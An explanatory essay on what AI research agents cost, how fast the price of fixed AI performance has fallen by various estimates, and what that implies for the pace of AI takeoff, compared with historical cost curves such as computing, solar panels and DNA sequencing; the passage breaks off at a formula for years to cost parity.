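# The cost of AI research agents and the pace of AI takeoff

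## What AI research agents cost and why it matters for takeoff

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks such as coding, running experiments and analyzing results with little human help. AI companies now use such agents to develop their next models, so better agents could speed up the development of still better ones. Researchers disagree about how far that loop can go. The answer depends partly on the price of agents and the supply of chips. An agent that matches a skilled researcher changes the pace of research little if it costs ten times as much, but at a tenth of the cost it lets a company buy far more research with the same budget, provided that agents can do enough of the work and that enough chips remain for experiments.

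### What an agent does and what it runs on

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as opening files, running commands, and starting jobs on a cluster of chips. The results come back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats for minutes or hours. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has stalled, or to test whether a change in the training method helps. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgment, covers the more scientific parts of the job: coming up with hypotheses, predicting how experiments will turn out, and analyzing their results.

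Agents are much better at some AI research tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Models process text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Developers charge outside customers a price per token, called the API price after the interface that connects customers' software to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Rereading text that the system has already processed and stored costs only $0.20 per million tokens, which matters because an agent rereads its working record at every step.

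In a hypothetical job, an agent reads 2 million new tokens for $16, rereads 45 million for $9 and writes 500,000 for $20, for a total of $45. If the same job would take a person three hours at $150 an hour, it would cost $450, so the cost ratio (the agent's cost divided by the human's for the same task) is 0.1. This assumes the agent succeeds on the first try. If half of all attempts fail, and the failures are obvious, the lab pays for an average of two attempts per success and the ratio doubles to 0.2, not counting the cost of anyone's time spent checking.

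A lab that runs its own agents uses chips rather than paying API prices, and three parts of its research compete for those chips. Training compute is the computing power for the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes to trial runs and tests that do not. Inference compute runs trained models, including research agents. Customers need inference compute too, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts serving them as one of a lab's main uses of chips. So even an agent with a low API price can take up chips that a lab short of them could have used to run an experiment or earn revenue.

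People often say "compute" without specifying what it is used for. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, not shortages of compute for training and experiments. This is a large omission. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power and final training runs used 10%.

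### Three quantities that all go by the name of cost

A claim that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive may refer to any of three measures. The first is the API price, which is the price per token. The second is cost at fixed performance, the lowest price at a given date of achieving a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The third is cost per task for the most capable model, which is what a buyer pays to have the best available system do one job.

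Anthropic's 2026 models show that a new model can cost more to run even as a given level of performance gets cheaper. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at double the token prices of its earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that the cost of a full run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent firm's set of tests, also doubled, from $4,970 to $9,940, for a 5.7% higher score. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in July Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 while keeping the lower Opus token prices. An index task cost $3.14 on Fable 5 and $2.34 on Opus 5, so Fable 5's level of performance became about a quarter cheaper within weeks.

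When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the prices for reading and writing tokens the same and cut the price of rereading by 75%. The cost per task still rose by 20%, to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Users can reduce this cost by lowering the model's effort setting. At one step below the maximum, it scored 65 instead of 66 on the index and cost $2.72 per task, over a dollar less.

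The same split appears over a longer period. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for the best-value models, while the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and wrote longer chains of reasoning, and a model with cheaper tokens could cost more overall because it used so many.

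The cost that matters for the pace of AI research depends on whether agents can already do the work. Once a model can do a research task, that task gets cheaper month by month as the cost of a given level of performance falls. When agents first become able to do a harder task, a lab has to pay for the most capable model, and the price of that model may not be falling.

### Time horizon, takeoff and self-sustaining acceleration

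The usual measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each agent on the same tasks, then fits a curve to find the human time at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. Tadepalli puts the horizon's doubling time at four to seven months.

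A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster. An agent with that horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are also closer to new hires than to someone who knows the project well.

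Time horizons also leave out cost. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, notes that METR runs its agents until their performance stops improving, with little regard for cost, so longer horizons might partly reflect heavier spending. Ord proposes an "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the hours a human would need for it. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same, but if costs grow faster, agents become less competitive with people even as they master longer tasks. Ord used a METR chart to put GPT-5's hourly cost at about $13 on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, the latter equal to the chart's human rate. Ord suspected that the price data for OpenAI's models were too high, so the absolute figures are unreliable. The difference between the two figures is a reason to distrust any single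 cost ratio for "AI agents" in general.

Takeoff is the period from when AI automates much of AI research to when it far exceeds human experts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that takeoff would last 1.5 years for a lab working at full speed.

Self-sustaining acceleration, which some authors call a software intelligence explosion, is AI progress that keeps speeding up while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Cheap agents alone do not produce it. If agents became ten times cheaper overnight and then improved no further, research would speed up once but would not keep accelerating. The acceleration lasts only if each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Tadepalli illustrates this difficulty with the removal of duplicated text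 from training data, an easy gain that a lab can make only once.

Economists describe such responses with elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given level of performance. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1%, counting the help from better AI. Below that threshold, growth in efficiency slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

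### What a million dollars buys

Suppose a lab has $1 million for research labor. At $150 an hour, it can hire people for about 6,700 hours. If agents could do all of the work at a cost ratio of 0.1, the same money would buy ten times as much work.

Now suppose agents can do only half of the tasks a project requires, and people must do the rest. A project that used to take the whole $1 million budget now needs $500,000 for people and $50,000 for agents. The budget covers about 1.8 projects, compared with ten if agents could do every task. If the agents were free, it would cover two.

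| Share of the work agents can do | Agents at half the human cost | Agents at a tenth of the human cost | Free agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 projects | 1.8 projects | 2 projects |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 projects | 5.3 projects | 10 projects |
| All | 2 projects | 10 projects | No limit from labor costs |

When agents do half of a lab's research work at a tenth of the human cost, the lab would gain very little from cheaper agents. It would gain much more from agents that could do more of the tasks. Once agents do nine-tenths of the work, their price matters a great deal again.

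The ceiling of two depends on how well research tasks can substitute for one another. Inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes, and substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, like butter and margarine. The elasticity of substitution measures where a pair of inputs falls between those extremes. The scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below 1, but need not when it is above 1. The example treats research tasks as strict complements. Real tasks can probably partly substitute for one another, since a team with unlimited free coding can try many variants of an idea and think less carefully about which one to try. At the elasticity Tadepalli uses, which is still below 1, free agents that automate half the tasks could raise the pace of research to at most about six times the humans-only pace.

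The budget also leaves out the compute for experiments. Agents can design a thousand trial runs in an afternoon, but the lab needs chips to run them. Whether more agent labor can substitute for scarce experimental compute is an open question, and *TasteVal* offers a little evidence. It found that Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of the same experimental compute when given progressively more tokens to think about its experiments. The most expensive setup used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as the model's ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more in total. But the margin of error ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so going beyond the ordinary maximum may have gained nothing.

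### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, that machines could drive their own improvement. He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, that machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

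The half-automated budget is no objection to Good's argument, because his machine can do all of the intellectual work. But the argument assumes that an explosion needs only a sufficiently clever designer. It leaves out what the designer costs to run, how many copies the available hardware supports, and whether new designs need slow and expensive tests. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence, which leaves open the possibility that those returns are low.

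Some definitions of AI capability also include cost. In its discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the Superintelligence Reading Group points out that "human-level" AI might mean a machine that equals a human at any price, or one that does so at the price of a human. These two have very different social consequences. Cunningham and colleagues use the stricter definition for research. They say AI can automate research only when it makes improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost".

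Cunningham and colleagues trace the economic side of the question to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who worked out when automation could make growth accelerate, and to Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, which centered on computing power. In their model, full automation might not lead to Good's explosion, either because ideas get harder to find or because human labor, data, or any of the three kinds of compute runs short. They found almost no public data on how much labs spend on one of those kinds, the inference compute used for research.

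## Price records: the falling cost of a fixed level of performance

The simplest record of AI prices is what developers have charged per token. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts the fall in input-token prices since 2020 at about 60-fold, comparing OpenAI's GPT-3 with its GPT-5.6 Luna. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gets 600-fold by comparing GPT-3 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model from early 2025. Both figures are correct for the models compared, but GPT-3 could do far less than either newer model, so neither figure shows how much cheaper any particular piece of work has become.

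AI gets cheaper mainly when a new model matches an older one at lower cost. Developers seldom change the price of a model they already sell. Gundlach and colleagues, who worked from archived price pages, found only one such change among the proprietary models in their data. Researchers therefore measure the decline by holding performance fixed and tracking the lowest cost of achieving it, rather than by following a single model over time.

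### How to build a price series

Epoch AI published the best-known series in March 2025. Its researchers chose a benchmark and a score to match, usually one that was a record when a well-known model achieved it. They went through models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than every earlier model. Then they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Such a line represents a constant percentage fall, and its slope gives the factor by which the price fell each year.

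The table shows how the price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, has changed over time. Prices are per million tokens, with input tokens weighted three to one over output tokens.

| Date | Cheapest model so far at or above 33% | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
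| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 310 in the 21 months from the first row to the last, equivalent to a factor of 27 per year. The fitted line gives a factor of 40 per year because it uses all six points and the steepest falls came in the middle. The price barely changed after May 2024.

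The table also shows that the price record can depend heavily on one model. Claude 3 Haiku cut the price twelvefold within about a week of Mistral Large's release, but it only just reached the required score. Had it scored a point lower, the price would have stayed at $6 until April. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at around 3 points. The required score of 33% is also low, since guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

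Epoch AI did the same for six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, math, coding and chat, each at several scores. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Much of this spread comes from converting short records into yearly rates. The fastest decline, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four models released within seven months, during which the price fell about 60-fold. One of the slowest, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test, is based on a 27-fold fall over 18 months.

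When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median price decline rose from a factor of 50 per year to a factor of 200 per year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that price declines had recently sped up. That may be right, but excluding the earlier data also makes every price record shorter.

### Why the MIT estimate is lower

Gundlach and colleagues, a team at MIT, published the first version of their estimate in November 2025 and got much lower numbers. They priced the whole benchmark instead of the token. For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then kept the models that offered the best value, dropping any that an earlier model beat on both score and cost, and estimated this equation:

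log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here c is the yearly change in the logarithm of cost at a given score. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The equation fits a single trend to all the best-value models, whatever their scores.

The price of a fixed level of performance fell by an estimated factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a mock version of the AIME, a high-school math competition, and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, running from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond and from 0.7 to 32 for SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points. The SWE-bench Verified data are therefore consistent with no fall at all. This uncertainty matters because software work is the closest of the three to what research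 agents do.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch AI's. First, they count tokens. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write out long chains of thought before answering and so use far more tokens. Second, Gundlach and colleagues' prices start in April 2024 and miss the early years of the market. Third, their dataset has almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

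The third reason, the larger sample of models, looks the strongest because it reduces the effect of a few dramatic releases. Epoch AI checked whether counting tokens would change its own results and found that the cost of running a benchmark had fallen about as fast as the price per token. The largest discrepancy was 200 times per year against 400. The choice of period should, if anything, have raised the MIT estimate, because Epoch AI's fastest declines all began after January 2024.

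How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, prices fell by a factor of 31 per year in the top band and 1.7 per year in the bottom band.

Other estimates vary just as widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Erol and colleagues (2025) on the "cost-of-pass", the price of one attempt divided by its chance of success. By this measure, costs fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500, a set of math problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 per year on the 2024 AIME.

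WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, comes closer to AI research. A model writes code, sees how it performed, and tries again, for five rounds. GPT-4's 2023 result cost about 60 cents per task, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later open model, matched it for about 0.14 cents. Across all score levels, the cost of a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, a roughly 64-fold drop per year. Other reasonable fits give drops of 33-fold to 145-fold. A shorter record from Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises, shows a similar or faster decline. Both records use cost data from later runs of earlier models, which could distort the trend for open models because their prices change more often.

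### Hardware, competition and algorithms

A price can fall because chips get better, because sellers accept smaller profits, or because algorithms become more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency matters most for takeoff, since self-sustaining acceleration has to happen without more chips. Sellers also have to stop cutting profit margins once prices reach the cost of running the model.

To separate the three, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model. None can charge much more than the cost of running it without losing customers to the others, so the lowest price should follow that cost closely. The developer of a closed model has no rival selling the same model. If prices fall faster across the whole market than for open-weight models alone, shrinking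 margins are a likely reason.

The hardware share comes from an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% per year, or by a factor of 1.4. Newer data from Epoch AI show a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of about 1.5 times per year over nine years. Dividing the yearly price decline for open-weight models by the hardware factor gives the gain from algorithms.

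| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total fall in cost | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The first three rows multiply to the total, apart from rounding. Math problems got cheaper about twice as fast as science questions, and on these figures competition accounts for the whole difference. Algorithmic gains are almost the same on both tests, which makes the estimate of about 3 times per year more believable than either total. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips could run about three times as many agents of a given ability each year as the year before.

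In an earlier working version, the same team reached a similar range by instead comparing the prices of old and new models on a single date. All the models ran on current hardware, so the comparison needed no hardware correction. The team estimated algorithmic gains for open-weight models at 3 to 12 times per year, depending on the method. They concluded that, with limited investment and hardware, an AI workforce could not grow overwhelmingly fast unless algorithmic progress sped up. Input tokens were also getting cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, so the cost of running an agent that writes a lot would fall more slowly than the blended price.

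The figure of 3 is uncertain and applies only to best-value models. Its confidence interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Across all open-weight models, the estimated gain on that test disappears after the hardware adjustment, perhaps because many developers were aiming for speed or for skills the test doesn't cover.

Leading labs also don't use open-weight models for their hardest research. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its combined index of capability. A constant lag wouldn't change the price trend. But if the leading labs have found ways to run models cheaply and haven't shared them, open-weight prices won't reflect those savings.

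### The record in 2026

Epoch AI replaced its 2025 series in September 2026. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of about 13 per year. Like the MIT series, the new series measures the cost of the whole answer. It covers five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill such as chess. Costs fell by a factor of 16 to 19 per year on math and 7 to 10 per year on games.

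Their most striking example again comes from GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 75% at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less.

Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of matching a given score falls more slowly as time passes. Just after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls 66% per quarter, or by a factor of 75 per year. Two years later, it falls 32% per quarter, or by a factor of 4.7 per year. At the early rate, a research job that costs $300 when an agent can first do it would cost about $100 three months later.

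Companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability briefly, until competitors catch up. If so, the early fall in prices overstates the fall in a lab's own costs, which start lower because a lab running its own model never pays the premium.

Records of cost per task also show a decline. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, uses the costs that Artificial Analysis measures when it runs its Intelligence Index. Reaching a given level on the index cost about a thirtieth as much as it had a year earlier.

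Cheap models are also catching up quickly on longer tasks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that budget models in mid-2026 matched the top models from one quarter earlier on most benchmarks of agent tasks and professional work.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the outlier, reporting a far slower decline. Zhu built price indexes from about 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models. The first index tracked the price of the same product from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and showed prices per token falling only about 10% per year. A second index adjusted for quality, using benchmark scores to estimate each model's ability, and fell by a factor of about 2.1 per year.

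This kind of index tracks listed prices across the market, including many models that few well-informed buyers would choose, while the other series track the cheapest model that performs well enough. Gundlach and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect, with declines slower by almost half when they included every model. A lab with engineers who can test and switch models should do better than the market average, but it may not do as well as the cheapest-model series suggest, because it has to find a model that is good at each task, and testing takes work.

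### What the price series leave out

All of these series measure prices, which can diverge from what a lab running its own agents pays for chips, power and staff. Commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to customers. Epoch AI examined whether falling profit margins explained its 2025 results and found no clear evidence either way. The best available check is the open-weight estimates, which still show a several-fold yearly decline.

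Benchmark questions also leak into training data, and developers may choose data that resemble a well-known test. A small, cheap model can then match a larger model's earlier score without matching its broader ability, so the price of that ability seems to fall faster than it does. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that such practices seemed to have become more common since 2024, the same period in which it saw the fastest price declines.

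Zhu tested the effect of leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination. This hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But it changed the yearly rate of price decline by 0.49 log points, in an index that fell by 0.73 overall. So a leaderboard can rank models quite reliably and still give a poor estimate of how fast prices are falling.

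Studies also disagree about whether prices are still falling once token use is counted. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models had raised token use faster than token prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues also count tokens, as do Roodman and Bye, but both studies still find steep declines. The most likely explanation is again the difference between a typical purchase and the cheapest adequate one. Someone who moves to each new reasoning model as it comes out may pay no less per task, even though the cheapest way to meet a fixed standard now costs much less.

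The largest gap in these price records is their coverage of research work. Most of the series use questions with short, checkable answers, while research includes failed attempts that nobody notices at first and results that people have to spend time checking. WeirdML comes nearest to research, but its tasks are small.

*InferenceBench* (2026) is closer to real AI engineering. Its agents get two hours on a rented chip to make a language model run faster. A set of twelve runs costs between about $70 and $1,650, depending mostly on the API price of the agent's model. The chip accounts for a nominal $48 of that. The results are a snapshot from mid-2026 and show no trend, but they do show a limit on how much cheaper tokens can save. For the cheapest agents, the chip makes up about two-thirds of the bill, so a tenfold drop in token prices would cut the total by less than a third. A price series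 for exam questions doesn't include this limit, because the model is the only expense.

### Ord and Denain on reinforcement learning

Even if every fixed task keeps getting cheaper, the tasks that labs want done keep getting harder. Toby Ord, who also questioned whether agents' hourly costs were rising, argued that this is a serious problem because of how developers now improve models. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Ord, it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so a lab has to pay for more inference compute to get the benefit. A lab can spread the one-time expense of training over every later use of the model, but it has to pay for long outputs each time.

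Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on computing power. He relied on a chart of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the second gain is roughly half the first, matching the first would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

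Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agreed that reinforcement learning works largely through longer outputs and that the hardest new tasks have a high cost per use, but he disputed that the cost would last. Ord's analysis of agent costs included only models that were the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how cheap the same work became afterward.

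Denain's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

Denain estimated that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. He attributed the decline to distillation (training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones), briefer reasoning, and better chips and software for running models. He warned that the decline might slow, since there may be a size below which a model can't be a good general agent.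 Distilled models also seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks. He thought Epoch AI's own 2025 series was poor evidence for his case because it excluded reasoning models and was probably especially vulnerable to training for the test.

Denain objected to the data behind Ord's 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes, and better training methods can change the slope. He cited a much smaller-scale study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. His reply shows that Ord's figure is uncertain, but not that the true figure is much lower.

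The MIT data bear on Ord's first claim. If progress came mainly from longer outputs, it should look much slower once cost is held constant. It does on GPQA Diamond, where about half of the measured progress accompanied higher spending. On SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, the best models' scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had improved math and coding without directly raising inference costs. That counts against Ord's claim, because developers had used reinforcement learning most on math and coding. But the evidence is thin, because each of those two benchmarks had only five record-setting models.

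Denain is probably right about any given task, and the 13-fold yearly decline that Epoch AI later measured is faster than he assumed. But a lab's total spending can still rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold per year. Suppose the hardest research task agents can do this year costs $1,000. Next year that task might cost $100 to $200, while the hardest task agents can newly do would cost $3,000 if costs grew 3-fold, the low end of Gundlach's range. A lab that runs both tasks would spend nearly all of its money on the new one.

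## How prices fell for earlier technologies

AI prices have been recorded for only a few years, which is too short a time to show whether their fast decline will last. Records for some older technologies run for decades or centuries. Most of those technologies got cheaper far more slowly than AI has. The price of DNA sequencing fell as fast as AI's for about four years, and then the decline slowed sharply.

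### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters often describe falling costs with one of two rules. Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. The general form of the law is that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage each year.

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying airplanes, ties cost to production instead of time:

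cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is cumulative output (every unit made so far), a is a constant, and b determines how quickly cost falls as output grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls 20% with each doubling, b is about 0.32, and a tenfold fall takes slightly more than ten doublings, or about 1,300 times as much cumulative output. That takes about ten years if cumulative output doubles every year, and about fifty if it doubles every five years.

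When output Q grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall at the steady rate b × g, so it looks the same as Moore's law. The two laws differ when output growth changes. If an industry stopped expanding, cost would keep falling at the old rate under Moore's law but more and more slowly under Wright's law. This matters for self-sustaining acceleration because, if AI gets cheaper mainly through the industry's growth, a fixed supply of chips would slow the fall in cost.

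Experience alone probably can't explain how fast AI prices have fallen. If each doubling of cumulative output cut prices by 20%, cumulative output would have to grow 1,300-fold every year for prices to fall tenfold a year. Even if cumulative output grew tenfold a year, each doubling would have to halve prices to produce the same fall.

### How well the rules predict costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and several others on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between rules was about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies.

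The rules performed similarly because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every industry. Annual production rarely fell much, so the data provide little evidence about how costs change when an industry stops growing. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again had only a slight advantage. The two rules' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

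Forecast errors also grew with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale and found that the square root of the typical error grew by about 2.5% per year. For example, from data ending in 2009, they predicted that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

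Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a random walk with a trend. Each year's cost equals the previous year's, adjusted by the trend and by a random shock with a permanent effect. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53, each up to 20 years ahead and based on only five yearly changes in cost.

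The squared error of a forecast grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/5, where τ is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. By this formula, the typical error of a ten-year forecast is five times that of a one-year forecast. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Most of the 53 technologies improved slowly. The cost of most chemicals fell by 1% to 11% per year, while the cost of transistors fell by 39%. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% per year, or a factor of 2.3. Denain roughly estimates that AI prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, which is well outside this range. Technologies whose costs fell faster also had larger random shocks. For sequencing, the typical yearly shock was as large as the trend, which is a reason to expect AI prices to be hard to forecast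 too.

### Computing and light

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared clerks, mechanical calculators and computers by how fast they did standard calculations. The paper's unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. By this measure, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

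Nearly all of the decline in computing costs came after the mid-1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. After electronic computers arrived, costs fell by a factor of about 1.4 per year until 1980 and 1.9 per year after that. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in 1940 would not have predicted this faster decline.

Nordhaus also calculated the price of light itself, in lumen-hours, because an index of candle prices misses the savings when people switch to gas lamps. A candle gives off about 13 lumens. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned firewood and sesame oil and measured their brightness with a light meter.

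A household bulb produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about an hour. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives Nordhaus's estimates of how long people had to work to buy that much light: 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900, and less than half a second in 1992. The working time fell 45,000-fold, partly because wages rose.

Nordhaus (1994) found in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* that traditional price indexes had overstated growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of 900 to 1,600. Zhu's month-to-month index of listed AI prices had a similar weakness, because most of the savings come from switching to a new model.

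### Solar panels and DNA sequencing

In 1956 a solar panel cost $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen to $0.82, a factor of about 2,330, according to Farmer and Lafond. From 1980 to 2013 it fell by about 10% per year. They forecast that it would keep falling at that rate, but with a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

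The cost of DNA sequencing fell more dramatically. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centers it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full record.

| Date | Cost of sequencing a human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 |
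| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell about 170,000-fold in total, but very unevenly. It fell by a factor of 1.5 per year until October 2007, then by 5.5 per year for four years, then by 1.3 per year. The fast period began when the sequencing centers replaced their older method with machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once.

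Sequencing also shows that the price of a unit can fall faster than the price of a job. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of reading a million DNA bases fell about 100-fold, while the estimated cost of sequencing a genome fell only 21-fold. The new machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so NHGRI assumed that the machines had to read each base 30 times instead of 6. Similarly, reasoning models use more tokens per answer, so the cost of an answer has fallen less than the price of a token.

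Prices have continued to fall. In 2026, SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* listed competing offers of $200, $100 and $80 per genome. These are manufacturers' figures and may not cover the labor and overhead that NHGRI's record includes.

### From first demonstration to parity

Suppose an agent first matches a human researcher on some task at ten times the human's cost. The time until the agent costs the same as the human, or reaches parity, is:

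years to parity = log(starting cost ratio) / log(yearly factor)

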